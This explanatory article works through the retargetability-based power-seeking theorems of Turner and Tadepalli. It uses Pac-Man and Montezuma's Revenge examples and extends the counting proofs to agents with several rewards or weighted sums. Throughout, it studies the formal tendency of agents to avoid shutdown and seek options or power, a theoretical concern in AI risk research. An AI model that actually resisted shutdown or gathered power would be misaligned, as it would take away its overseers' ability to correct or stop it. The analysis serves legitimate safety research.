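# Do retargetability-based power-seeking theorems cover agents with several objectives or constraints?

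## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Power-seeking theorems describe behaviour that many different goals have in common. They formalise instrumental convergence, the older idea that an agent will usually do better, whatever its final goal, if it stays in operation, gathers resources and keeps its choices open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known statement of that idea in 2012, and people who worry about advanced AI often rely on it. If nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, designers who specify the wrong goal may be unable to switch the machine off. Sceptics reply that this worry attributes human instincts to machines that need not have them.

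Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, in a fixed environment with finitely many states and the right symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to stay active and keep a range of options available. Real agents are rarely optimal, which limits how far this result applies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed much of this limitation in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* by showing that the argument does not require optimality, only that a change of goal can redirect the agent's choice from one kind of outcome to another.

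The standard agent in both papers has one utility function, which assigns a single number to each outcome. An agent with several objectives, or with an objective and some constraints, does not fit that description. Whether the theorems cover it depends on which steps of the proof use the single utility function.

### One fork in Pac-Man

Turner and Tadepalli reduce the video game Pac-Man to one choice. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach an apple or a cherry.

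The fork has three *outcomes*, or end results that the agent can bring about: ghost, apple and cherry. In general, an agent chooses among *options*, which are probability distributions over outcomes, such as an even chance of apple or cherry. Here each option is a *sure outcome*, meaning that it leads to one outcome for certain. A *decision rule* takes a goal and a set of options and returns the probability of choosing each option. p(X | u) is the probability that the rule picks something in the set X when the goal is the utility function u. The set A contains only the ghost, and the set B contains the apple and the cherry.

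Suppose the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the apple and 0 for the cherry. An agent that maximises utility will go left, to the ghost. A *relabelling* permutes these three numbers among the outcomes, and there are six ways to do this.

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Maximiser picks | Minimiser picks | Boltzmann agent's chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | cherry | 99.3% |
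| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | apple | 99.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | apple | cherry | 0.7% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | apple | ghost | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | cherry | apple | 0.7% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | cherry | ghost | under 0.01% |

The maximiser dies in the first two rows and survives in the other four. Swapping the utilities of ghost and apple turns the first row into the third, and swapping those of ghost and cherry turns it into the last. The same two swaps turn the second row into the fourth and the fifth. Each goal under which the maximiser dies is therefore matched with two under which it survives, and the two pairs don't overlap.

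The other columns show the same pattern for different agents. A minimiser, which picks the outcome with the lowest utility, survives under four goals and dies under two, neither of which kills the maximiser. A Boltzmann agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(expected utility / temperature). The temperature here is 1, so the agent usually, but not always, takes the best option. It is more likely to die than to survive under exactly two goals.

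### Orbits, retargeting and the counting proof

There are infinitely many utility functions, so the claim that "most" of them favour survival has no definite meaning without a way to count them. Turner and Tadepalli count within a goal's *orbit*, the set of all variants that relabelling can produce. The six rows of the table make up one orbit. An orbit is smaller when utilities repeat, so the numbers 10, 0 and 0 have only three variants, one of which favours death. Because each count covers a single finite orbit, it doesn't require deciding how much weight goals built from 10, 5 and 0 deserve against goals built from other numbers.

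A variant favours B over A if the rule is more likely to choose something in B than something in A. A rule has an *n-fold tendency* towards B if, in every orbit, at least n times as many variants favour B over A as favour A over B:

number of variants with p(B) > p(A) ≥ n × number of variants with p(A) > p(B)

Ties count for neither side, and some rules produce many. A satisficer, which picks at random among the options that reach a threshold, ties in four of the six rows when the threshold is 3 and favours survival in the other two. An n-fold tendency also implies that B is at least as likely as A in at least n/(n+1) of each orbit, because at least that fraction of the variants that are not ties must favour B, and ties can only raise the share. For Pac-Man, this minimum is two thirds.

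A rule is *retargetable* from A to B if relabelling the goal can switch it from choosing in A to choosing in B. In the simplest version, one relabelling turns every goal under which the rule favours A into one under which it favours B. This gives a 1-fold tendency, meaning that for any goal, the rule favours B under at least as many relabelled versions as it favours A. For an n-fold tendency, the paper requires n relabellings that meet three conditions.

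1. Each relabelling turns every variant that favours A into a variant that favours B.
2. The relabelled goals are still among the goals under consideration.
3. Two different relabellings never produce the same variant, even from different starting points.

By Theorem 3.6, a rule that meets these conditions has an n-fold tendency towards B. If k variants in any orbit favour A, applying the first relabelling to them produces k different variants, because a relabelling is reversible. By the first two conditions, these are all legitimate goals that favour B. The same holds for each of the n relabellings, and by the third condition the n batches do not overlap. The orbit therefore holds at least n × k variants that favour B, which is what an n-fold tendency requires. In the Pac-Man table, k and n are both 2, and the four resulting variants fill the rest of the orbit.

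The result fails without the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli construct a rule that violates this condition. Adapted to the utilities in the table, listed in the order ghost, apple, cherry, their rule goes left under (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), and right under the other three variants. Swapping ghost with apple turns every deadly variant into a safe one, and so does swapping ghost with cherry. But both swaps produce the same three safe variants, so the count is three against three, and the two relabellings together show only a 1-fold tendency.

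The proof doesn't use utility, and the "goal" in Theorem 3.6 can be anything that relabellings act on. One of the paper's examples is a rule that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and goes left only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers retargets the rule from left to right, and each swap leads to a different number, so the rule has a 5-fold tendency to go right.

### Rules that depend only on expected utility

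Checking three conditions separately for every decision rule would be slow work. Theorem A.13, in the paper's appendix, settles the matter at once for a large family: the rules whose choice probabilities depend on the expected utilities of the options and on nothing else about them. (The expected utility of an option is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability that the option gives to that outcome.)

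Turner and Tadepalli count *copies* to say when B is larger than A, since both may contain lotteries as well as sure outcomes. B contains a copy of A if swapping some outcomes turns A into part of B. It contains n copies if there are n such swaps and each leaves the other copies unchanged. In Pac-Man, swapping ghost and apple turns A into the set that holds only the apple and leaves the cherry unchanged. Swapping ghost and cherry turns A into the set that holds only the cherry and leaves the apple unchanged, so B contains two copies of A.

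Now let C be the whole set of options. By Theorem A.13, a rule in the family has an n-fold tendency towards B over A if B contains n copies of A and the swaps that produce the copies leave C as a whole unchanged.

The proof uses the fact that swapping ghost and apple in both the utilities and the options leaves every expected utility unchanged, because each probability is still multiplied by the same number. A rule that depends only on expected utilities therefore treats the apple under the new goal exactly as it treated the ghost under the old one. Suppose that under the old goal the rule was more likely to choose the ghost than to choose a fruit. Under the new goal, it chooses the apple with the ghost's old probability, so it is at least that likely to choose a fruit. It chooses the ghost with the apple's old probability, which was lower. The new goal therefore favours B, as the first condition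 of Theorem 3.6 requires. The second condition holds because any three numbers form a valid utility function.

The third takes a slightly longer argument. Suppose that two deadly goals led to the same variant, one through the ghost–apple swap and the other through the ghost–cherry swap. The first swap gives the apple the ghost's old probability and leaves the cherry's unchanged. The ghost was likelier than the cherry under the first deadly goal, so the apple must be likelier than the cherry under the shared variant. By the same reasoning from the second deadly goal, the cherry must be likelier than the apple. This is a contradiction, so the two swaps cannot turn deadly goals into the same variant. This step uses the requirement that each swap leave the other copies alone.

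The result also depends on the condition on C, as an example that is not in the paper shows. Give Pac-Man three options: an even lottery between ghost and cherry, an even lottery between apple and cherry, and the apple for certain. Let A hold the first and B the second. Swapping ghost and apple turns A into B, so B contains a copy of A. But the same swap turns the certain apple into a certain ghost, which Pac-Man cannot choose. With utilities of 10, 4 and 0, a maximiser picks the ghost lottery under three of the six variants, the certain apple under two and the apple lottery under only one. A is therefore chosen more often than B, the reverse of the predicted tendency, because the certain apple is the best option in two variants where B would otherwise be, and no available option does the same to A.

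Theorem A.13 covers a wide family of decision rules. Turner and Tadepalli list maximising (with or without a random choice among tied best options), minimising, Boltzmann choice, satisficing, "best-of-k" and quantilising. In best-of-k, the agent draws k options at random and takes the best of them. If it draws twice, with replacement, from Pac-Man's three options, it takes the best option with probability 5/9, so it still favours death under two variants and survival under four. A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction of options ranked by expected utility. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. They still show the tendency, at least when the base distribution, from which they draw, gives every option equal probability. For unequal base distributions, Turner and Tadepalli only conjecture that the tendency survives if every option in B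 has at least as much base probability as every option in A.

So milder optimisation does not remove the tendency. The paper's example of a rule that does escape it is one that always makes the same choice. If Pac-Man goes left whatever his utilities, all six variants favour death and no relabelling changes that. This rule picks an option by its identity and ignores what the option is worth, so it is not retargetable and Theorem A.13 does not cover it. Ignoring the goal does not guarantee an escape, however. If Pac-Man picks one of the three outcomes at random, he survives two times in three under every variant. That rule counts as retargetable on a technicality, since no variant favours death and there is nothing to retarget. When relabelling cannot change part of a rule's behaviour, the outcomes that part favours matter as much as the fact that it is fixed.

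### Why the larger set counts as power

Theorem 3.6 is about sets and permutations, and its statement does not use the word "power". The connection to power comes from how A and B are interpreted. Pac-Man can reach the apple or the cherry only if he stays alive, and a dead Pac-Man can do nothing further, so choosing from the larger set keeps more possibilities within reach. Turner and colleagues, who also give a formal measure of power, define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. By that definition, a move towards the larger set is a move towards power.

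The numbers grow quickly in richer settings, such as Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect treasure. Turner and Tadepalli compare the screens an agent can see after 1,000 steps if it has stayed in the first room with those it can see only if it has left. The second group is far larger, because leaving opens up more rooms and more combinations of items and points. For an agent that maximises the reward of the final screen, the tendency to leave is at least as strong as the ratio of the second group's size to the first's, rounded down. This confirmed a conjecture from the earlier work that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, right should be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

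In the same game, the result depends on what gets relabelled. The agent has five possible first moves. Suppose it will die unless it chooses to climb down a ladder. If the goal attaches rewards to first moves, the four other moves outnumber the ladder, and a maximiser has a 4-fold tendency to avoid the ladder and die. If the goal attaches rewards to later results, such as the room in which the agent ends up, most variants favour the ladder, since survival leads to more results. Both counts are correct, but only the second resembles what people mean by seeking power.

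The theorem also does not predict what any one agent will do. The count of four variants in six becomes a probability of two thirds only if each variant is equally likely to be the agent's actual goal. An agent with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for ghost, apple and cherry always goes left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be likelier to specify some members of an orbit than others, and that designers usually try to write a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. The theorem does support a claim about probability under one natural assumption, that someone knows nothing that distinguishes the outcomes and treats their utilities as independent draws from one distribution. Relabelling the outcomes then leaves that person's uncertainty unchanged, so the orbit has a single member and B must be at least as likely as A.

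That assumption describes an observer's ignorance of an agent's goal, but a real agent's goal has a more specific source. The 2019 paper cautions that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishing what would be useful for many goals from what agents will in fact pursue.

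## How to test a rule that uses several rewards

An agent with several objectives gives each outcome a list of scores instead of the usual single number. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists four papers, published between 2016 and 2023, that prove power-seeking theorems, and none deals with such an agent. The theorems extend to it with very little extra work, because the proof depends on how relabelling moves scores around, not on how many scores each outcome has. The extension below follows from lemmas that Turner and Tadepalli proved, but they don't state it, and the worked figures aren't theirs either.

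### Goals as tables

With d outcomes and k rewards, the goal is a table U with d rows and k columns, where each row is the reward vector of one outcome. Here is the Pac-Man fork with two rewards.

| Outcome | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 10 | 0 |
| Apple | 5 | 5 |
| Cherry | 0 | 10 |

The ghost is best on the first reward, the cherry is best on the second, and the apple is halfway on both. The first column alone gives the single utility function from the earlier version of the fork.

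Here a reward vector is always a row of the table. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which restates Theorem 3.6 for agents that learn from rewards, instead uses the phrase for a column, which lists one reward's values across all d states. Thorstad also models rewards as a single column in his account of Turner and colleagues' theorem about optimal policies. Both describe the case k = 1.

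A joint relabelling moves whole rows. For example, swapping ghost and apple gives the ghost (5, 5) and the apple (10, 0), and leaves the cherry at (0, 10). The three rows differ, so the orbit has six variants. None of them contains an outcome that scores 10 on both rewards, because none of the three rows does.

### Why relabelling leaves expected rewards unchanged

An option x is a list of d probabilities, one for each outcome. Its expected reward vector is xᵀU, the average of the rows of U weighted by those probabilities. For example, an even lottery between ghost and cherry has the expected reward vector (5, 5).

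Swapping ghost and apple in both the option and the table makes the option an even lottery between apple and cherry. The apple now has the vector (10, 0) and the cherry still has (0, 10), so the expected reward vector is (5, 5) again.

This holds for every relabelling. A relabelling corresponds to a permutation matrix P, a square grid of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying by P reorders the entries of x and the rows of U in the same way, and PᵀP is the identity matrix, so

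(Px)ᵀ(PU) = xᵀPᵀPU = xᵀU.

Turner and Tadepalli use the same calculation with a single column u in place of U. The calculation still works with more columns because P acts on each column separately.

### The proof for several rewards

The extended result has three assumptions. First, the goals are all d-by-k tables. Second, B contains n copies of A, and the swaps that produce the copies leave the full option set C unchanged. Third, the rule's probability of choosing from any set X of options depends only on the expected reward vectors of the options in X and in C. Under these assumptions, in every orbit, at least n times as many tables favour B over A as favour A over B.

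The proof relies on Lemma B.9 in Turner and Tadepalli's appendix. That lemma gives an n-fold tendency whenever the set of goals is closed under relabelling, B contains n copies of A, and the choice probabilities p have two properties:

- Applying one of the swaps φ to both the set and the goal never lowers the probability, so p(X | U) ≤ p(φX | φU).
- Adding options to a set never lowers the probability of choosing from it.

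In the lemma, a goal can be anything that relabellings act on, so it can be a table instead of a list of d numbers.

Both properties hold here. Swapping outcomes in the options and the table leaves every expected reward vector as it was, and C is also the same set as before, so p(X | U) and p(φX | φU) are equal. The second property holds for any probability. (The inequality in the first property is no weaker than an equality, since each swap undoes itself and applying it twice gives the inequality in the other direction.)

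To see why the lemma works, take a table U that favours A and a swap φ that turns A into part of B. Then

p(A | φU) = p(φA | U) ≤ p(B | U) < p(A | U) = p(φA | φU) ≤ p(B | φU).

The two equalities follow from the joint relabelling. The two weak inequalities hold because φA is part of B, and the strict one holds because U favours A. Comparing the first and last terms shows that φU favours B.

Finally, different swaps never lead to the same table. The argument for the ghost–apple and ghost–cherry swaps still works with two copies of A in place of the apple and the cherry, because it uses only choice probabilities and each swap leaves the other copy unchanged. None of these steps depends on the number of columns.

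### Averaging before or after combining the rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from several reward signals at once. These agents often use a function that turns a vector of rewards into one number. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes two common settings by when the agent applies this function. Under scalarised expected returns, the agent averages the reward vectors and then applies the function. Under expected scalarised returns, it applies the function to each result and then averages. The two settings agree when the function is linear, but otherwise they can favour different policies.

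Suppose the function multiplies the two rewards, and compare the certain apple with an even lottery between ghost and cherry. Both have the expected reward vector (5, 5), so an agent that averages over outcomes before multiplying scores both at 25. An agent that multiplies before averaging scores the apple at 25 and the lottery at 0, because one of the two rewards is zero in each outcome of the lottery.

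*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes the same contrast with a product of rewards. One of its two policies earns 1.5 times as much of each reward on average, but the product of its rewards is zero on every run. The survey recommends averaging before multiplying when the same user runs the policy many times and the returns add up, and multiplying first when, for example, each run serves a different user.

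An agent that averages first uses only expected reward vectors, so the extended result covers it directly. The result doesn't cover an agent that multiplies first, because that agent ranks two options differently even though they have the same expected vector. It still has the tendency, because multiplying first gives an ordinary utility function, with a value of 0 for the ghost, 25 for the apple and 0 for the cherry. A joint relabelling moves these products together with the rows, so the swap preserves the expected utilities and Lemma B.9 applies as before.

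The same reasoning covers any rule that depends only on how likely each option is to produce each reward vector. Such a rule can take risk into account, for example by avoiding options with a wide spread of results, but it cannot treat two outcomes differently when they have the same reward vector.

### Relabelling each reward separately

Joint relabelling assumes that an outcome's scores belong together. If the two rewards instead have unrelated sources, any arrangement of the first could occur with any arrangement of the second, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 tables in the example.

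The n-fold tendency still holds when the two columns are moved separately. Moving both in the same way is a special case of this, so the larger orbit divides into joint orbits that don't overlap. Each joint orbit has at least n tables that favour B for every one that favours A, so the larger orbit does too.

The next table shows the count for an agent that picks the sure outcome with the highest product and breaks ties at random. Each row is one joint orbit of six variants.

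| Reward vectors in the orbit | Variants favouring the ghost | Variants favouring fruit | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0), (5,5), (0,10) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (10,10), (5,5), (0,0) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (10,10), (5,0), (0,5) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (10,5), (5,10), (0,0) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (10,5), (5,0), (0,10) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (10,0), (5,10), (0,5) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| All 36 tables | 10 | 22 | 4 |

The ties occur when the ghost and one fruit share the highest product, so each side has a probability of one half. Overall, 22 tables favour survival and 10 favour death, which exceeds the two-to-one ratio that the result guarantees.

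The argument fails if only one column is permuted while the other stays fixed. The six resulting tables then include one from each joint orbit, and a count that holds within each orbit need not hold across these six. The result depends on which outcome the fixed reward favours. For example, if the second reward always gives 10 to the ghost, 5 to the apple and 0 to the cherry, while the first reward takes all six arrangements, the same agent favours the ghost in three tables and fruit in two, with one tie. If the second reward always gives the ghost 0, the agent survives in all six.

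### Four checks

The assumptions of the proof translate into four questions about an agent.

1. **What varies between agents?** The answer determines which goals belong in an orbit. Whole reward vectors may move among the outcomes, or each reward may move separately, and the proof covers both. If all agents share one table and differ only in how much weight they give each column, relabelling outcomes does not turn one agent's goal into another's, and the proof does not apply as it stands.

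2. **Is that set of goals closed under relabelling?** Relabelling an allowed goal must produce another allowed goal. The set of all tables is closed. So is the set of tables in which every outcome's two scores add up to 10, as long as whole rows move together. A set that singles out an outcome is not closed. If designers always give the ghost (10, 0), for instance, only two variants of the example remain, and an agent that maximises the first reward dies under both.

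3. **Does B contain copies of A, and do the swaps leave the full option set unchanged?** This depends only on the options, so the answer for one reward is also the answer for any number of rewards.

4. **Does the rule name any particular outcome?** To find out, swap two outcomes in both the options and the table. If the choice probabilities don't swap as well, some part of the rule depends on an outcome's identity and not on its scores.

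An agent that passes all four has an n-fold tendency towards B, where n is the number of copies. The product agent passes with n = 2, because all tables are allowed, the apple and the cherry are two copies of the ghost, and the agent chooses based only on products.

A set can have more options than another without containing copies of it, so counting options is not enough. Suppose that going left leads Pac-Man to the ghost for certain, while going right offers two lotteries: a 70% chance of apple and 30% of cherry, or the reverse. Right has more options, but no relabelling of outcomes turns a certain ghost into a lottery. Suppose also that a single reward assigns utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes in some order. If the ghost is worth 9, the better lottery is worth at most 7. A maximiser therefore goes left and dies whenever the ghost's utility is 10 or 9, which is the case in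 four of the six variants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* cautions that the existing theorems make substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces, and the requirement of copies is one of them.

Small details can change the answer to the question about naming outcomes. "Avoid any outcome that scores below 3 on the second reward" passes because it applies to whichever outcome has the low score, but "Avoid the ghost" fails because it names a particular outcome. A fixed reward can make a rule fail either the second or the fourth question, depending on whether one describes the reward as part of the goal or the rule, but the proof fails either way.

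Tie-breaking is a common way for a rule to depend on an outcome's name without anyone noticing. If the product agent resolves every tie in favour of the ghost, nothing changes in the example, because the apple's vector always has the highest product on its own. But in the orbit of (10, 5), (5, 10) and (0, 0), the four variants where the ghost ties for the highest product now favour the ghost, and the count becomes four to two for death.

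The extreme case is a table of zeros. Relabelling cannot change it, so its orbit has one member, and this agent chooses the ghost when given that table. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a rule that favours A under an all-zero reward cannot be retargetable over any set of goals that includes that reward. They exclude the all-zero reward from their analysis of learning in Montezuma's Revenge because an agent that receives no reward tends to stay in the first room.

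### When an agent fails a check

A rule that fails a check may still have the tendency, because Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a sufficient condition, and the four checks are only one way to establish retargetability.

An agent that picks the apple whatever the table contains fails the fourth check, because swapping ghost and apple in the table does not make it pick the ghost. But it survives under every variant of every goal, so it has the tendency in the strongest possible form. An agent that always picks the ghost fails the same check and never survives. Failing the check therefore does not show whether an agent has the tendency.

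If a rule fails the test, one can count the variants in each orbit directly, as with the ghost-favouring tie-break, or try Lemma B.7, from which Turner and Tadepalli derive Lemma B.9. Lemma B.7 has looser conditions, which allow some bias as long as it does not work against B. The agent that always picks the apple meets them, because no variant favours A and the apple's probability never changes.

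### Comparing three sets

The phrase "most variants favour B over A" sounds like a ranking, and rankings are transitive: if B is above A and D is above B, then D is above A. Tendencies need not behave this way. Consider a rule with three goals that relabelling turns into one another, and with these choice probabilities:

| Goal | Ghost | Apple | Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
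| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The ghost is more likely than the apple under goals 2 and 3, the apple is more likely than the cherry under goals 1 and 3, and the cherry is more likely than the ghost under goals 1 and 2. Each comparison is a 2-fold tendency, so together they form a cycle. Majority votes can form the same kind of cycle when three voters rank three candidates in different orders.

The circle is consistent with Theorem 3.6. Only goal 1 favours the apple over the ghost, and relabelling can turn it into goal 2 or goal 3, so the rule is retargetable from apple to ghost in two ways. The other two comparisons work similarly.

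This rule fails the fourth check. The apple has probability 1/2 under goal 1, but when we swap ghost with apple and goal 1 with goal 2, the ghost has probability only 1/3. But a second example shows that passing the checks does not restore transitivity.

Let Pac-Man choose among the six lotteries that assign probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to the three outcomes in some order. In the order ghost, apple, cherry, consider three of them:

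- x = (50%, 30%, 20%)
- y = (30%, 50%, 20%)
- z = (30%, 20%, 50%)

Swapping ghost and apple turns x into y, and swapping apple and cherry turns y into z. Both swaps leave the set of six lotteries unchanged. A Boltzmann agent, which chooses better options with higher probability, therefore passes all four checks for y against x and for z against y, with n = 1 each time. If the three utilities are all different, each comparison splits the variants three to three.

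But for utilities of 10, 1 and 0, x has the higher expected utility in four of the six variants and z in only two. For example, when the ghost is worth 0, the apple 10 and the cherry 1, x is worth 3.2 and z is worth 2.5. The agent therefore doesn't tend to choose z over x, even though it has such a tendency at each step in between. The third check fails for this pair because all three probabilities have to move, so no single swap turns x into z.

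If every option is a sure outcome and the sets don't overlap, this problem doesn't arise for agents that pass the checks. The number of copies then depends only on the sizes of the sets, and comparisons of size are transitive.

For other cases, Turner and Tadepalli prove a limited form of transitivity in Lemma B.1. If most variants favour B over A, they also favour B′ over A′, provided that under every goal B′ is at least as likely as B and A′ is at most as likely as A. The tendency therefore still holds if options are added to B or removed from A, as long as the agent chooses from the same full set C. Turner and Tadepalli need this lemma for Montezuma's Revenge, where their count concerns the final screen. An agent that ends on a screen reachable only by leaving the first room must have left, so leaving is at least as likely as ending on such a screen. It can be more likely, because an agent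 can also leave, return and finish on a screen it could have reached without leaving. The lemma extends the tendency from the final screens to leaving.

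## Weighted sums of rewards

The usual way to turn several rewards into one number is to multiply each reward by a weight and add the results. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) calls this the most common and straightforward technique, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as "by far the most popular" for sequential decisions with several objectives. Whether the power-seeking theorems cover such an agent depends on what differs between agents. If the outcomes' scores vary and the weights stay fixed, the original theorem applies unchanged. If designers fix the scores and tune the weights, additional outcomes in which the agent survives may not strengthen the tendency to survive.

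### Fixed weights

Let w be the list of k weights. An option x has the expected reward vector xᵀU, so its weighted sum is (xᵀU)w, or xᵀ(Uw). This is the expected utility of x under the single utility function u = Uw. An agent that maximises the weighted sum is therefore an ordinary utility maximiser, and Theorem A.13 covers it. The theorem also covers its other rules when they use the weighted sum as their utility.

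In the Pac-Man fork, the ghost scores (10, 0), the apple (5, 5) and the cherry (0, 10). With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are 7, 5 and 3. A joint relabelling moves these totals among the outcomes, because (PU)w = P(Uw). The ghost has the highest total in two of the six variants, so a maximiser survives in the other four. A Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 picks the highest total less reliably than it did with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, because the totals are closer together. It dies with a probability of 87% when the ghost has the highest total, 12% when the ghost is in the middle and 2% when it is last. It is therefore still more likely to survive than die in four of the six variants.

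With equal weights, every outcome has a total of 5, and all six tables produce the same utility function. An agent that breaks ties at random survives with probability 2/3 whichever table it has, so all six variants favour survival. An agent that breaks every tie in favour of the ghost always dies, and it fails the check against naming outcomes. When several tables produce the same utility function, each variant of Uw comes from the same number of tables in the orbit, so counting tables gives the same ratio as counting utility functions.

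The weights can be negative, since any list of d numbers is a valid utility function. They can also differ between agents, as long as the tables vary too. Relabelling outcomes doesn't change w, so agents with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 form separate orbits from agents with other weights, and every one of these orbits has the tendency.

### Fixed scores and adjustable weights

Designers usually choose a few measurable quantities, such as distance covered and fuel saved, rather than give each outcome an unrelated list of scores. They then adjust the weights until the agent behaves as they want. All the agents they might build this way share one table U and differ only in the weights w, so the permutations that turn one agent into another act on the k weights, not on the outcomes.

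If z is an option's expected reward vector, the option's weighted sum is zᵀw. This has the same form as the expected utility xᵀu, with expected rewards in place of probabilities and weights in place of utilities. The entries of z need not be positive or add up to 1, but Turner and Tadepalli note that their results about lotteries hold for any vectors, so Theorem A.13 applies to reward vectors. Its conditions on copies and on the full set of options stay the same, except that each swap exchanges two rewards instead of two outcomes.

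Suppose shutdown scores (1, 0) on two objectives and every survival outcome scores (0, 1). With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, shutdown is worth 0.7 and survival 0.3, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum shuts down. With the weights swapped, it survives. This gives one weighting that leads to shutdown and one that leads to survival, however many survival outcomes there are. If we instead keep the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and permute the reward vectors among the outcomes, the agent shuts down only when shutdown gets the vector (1, 0).

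| Survival outcomes | Variants when reward vectors move (shutdown : survival) | Variants when weights move (shutdown : survival) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 : 2 | 1 : 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 : 1,000 | 1 : 1 |

The thousand survival outcomes share one reward vector, so they provide only one copy of shutdown. Even adding outcomes with different reward vectors could not raise the ratio, because two weights have at most two arrangements. If one arrangement leads to shutdown, at most one leads to survival. With k weights there are at most k! arrangements, which is 24 for four weights.

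Duplicates do affect a Boltzmann agent, which gives each option its own share of probability. With two survival outcomes, weights of 0.7 on shutdown and 0.3 on survival, and a temperature of 1, the agent survives 57% of the time even though shutdown has the higher score. With the weights swapped, it survives 75% of the time. A separate objection to the theorems is that duplicated outcomes shouldn't count at all.

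The choice of rewards can strengthen the tendency or reverse it. An agent might choose among two shutdown outcomes and three survival outcomes to maximise a sum of three rewards with different positive weights. If both shutdown outcomes score (1, 0, 0) and the survival outcomes score (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), the agent survives under four of the six ways to assign the weights to the rewards. That is more than the three fifths it would reach if the five outcomes had different utilities and those utilities were permuted among them. If the shutdown outcomes instead score (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and every survival outcome scores (0, 0, 1), the agent shuts down under four of the six. In both cases, the agent more often chooses the group of outcomes that offers more kinds of reward.

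The count also depends on the units of each reward. Suppose designers record the second reward, an amount of money, in cents instead of dollars. Each survival outcome now scores (0, 100), and the agent survives whether the weights are (0.7, 0.3), where survival wins by 30 to 0.7, or (0.3, 0.7), where it wins by 70 to 0.3. Swapping the rewards cannot turn (1, 0) into (0, 100), so B no longer contains a copy of A and the theorem does not apply. Relabelling outcomes avoids this problem, because changing a unit and adjusting the weight to match leaves Uw unchanged.

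Finally, the set of allowed weights must be closed under permutation. If designers always give the first reward more weight than the second, the swap from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7) produces an agent they would never build. In the example with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), every agent they build shuts down.

### Item weights in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli analyse a weighted reward in Montezuma's Revenge. At the end of an episode, the agent receives a reward for the items it holds, and each of the four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets) has its own weight. For example, a sword might be worth 5 and a key 2. If the agent stays in the first room, it finishes with either a key or nothing.

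The paper first considers a learning algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where the agent can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. All the weights are positive, and no two are equal. The paper argues that an agent that stays in the first room must value the key above the sword, so swapping those two weights makes it leave to get the sword.

This swap is never needed. When both weights are positive, a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone, so an algorithm that finds the best inventory within reach will leave under every arrangement of the weights. The conclusion still holds in a stronger form, but the algorithm is retargetable only in the trivial sense that no variant favours staying. The swap would matter if the agent could carry only one item. It would then stay when the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, and leave when the weights are reversed.

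The paper's appendix gives a stronger result for an agent that can explore the whole level and always picks a final screen with the highest reward. This agent can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. These inventories are three copies of the key-only inventory, each obtained by swapping the key's weight with another item's. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that the agent has a 3-fold tendency to leave the first room, so leaving is at least as likely as staying for at least three quarters of the weight arrangements in any orbit.

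The ratio is no higher because weights can be negative. Suppose the weights are 5, −1, −2 and −3, and the agent can hold at most one item of each kind. The best inventory then contains only the item worth 5. In 18 of the 24 arrangements that item is a sword, a torch or an amulet, which the agent must leave the first room to get. In the other six it is the key, which the agent can get without leaving. If all four weights are negative, an empty inventory is best. The agent in the proof then picks at random among the screens that show an empty inventory, most of which require leaving the first room.

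This guarantee is much weaker than the one for rewards attached directly to final screens, which grows with the number of screens. With four weights, this guarantee is three to one regardless of the number of screens.

A learning algorithm also has to find these inventories before their weights can affect its behaviour. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in the standard form of Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. If so, its rewards for items would be zero whatever the weights, so permuting the weights would not change its training or retarget it, and it would stay in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, to be much more retargetable, but they do not test this.

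A simpler problem in the paper shows how exploration makes retargeting possible. A learner chooses among five actions with fixed rewards, exploring at random with probability ε on each trial and otherwise taking the action that looks best so far. After T trials, it finds the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 12% after 5 trials and 92% after 100. Turner and Tadepalli show that with 100 trials, the learner has a 4-fold tendency to choose from a set of four actions over the remaining one. By contrast, random exploration in Montezuma's Revenge rarely reaches any reward.

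Poor exploration also limits how well moving rewards between outcomes can retarget an agent. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for the opening state and 0 elsewhere, it learns to stay there. Moving that reward to the end of the game should make the agent play until the end, but most learning algorithms of the time could not complete a task with such sparse rewards, so the change would not have redirected them.

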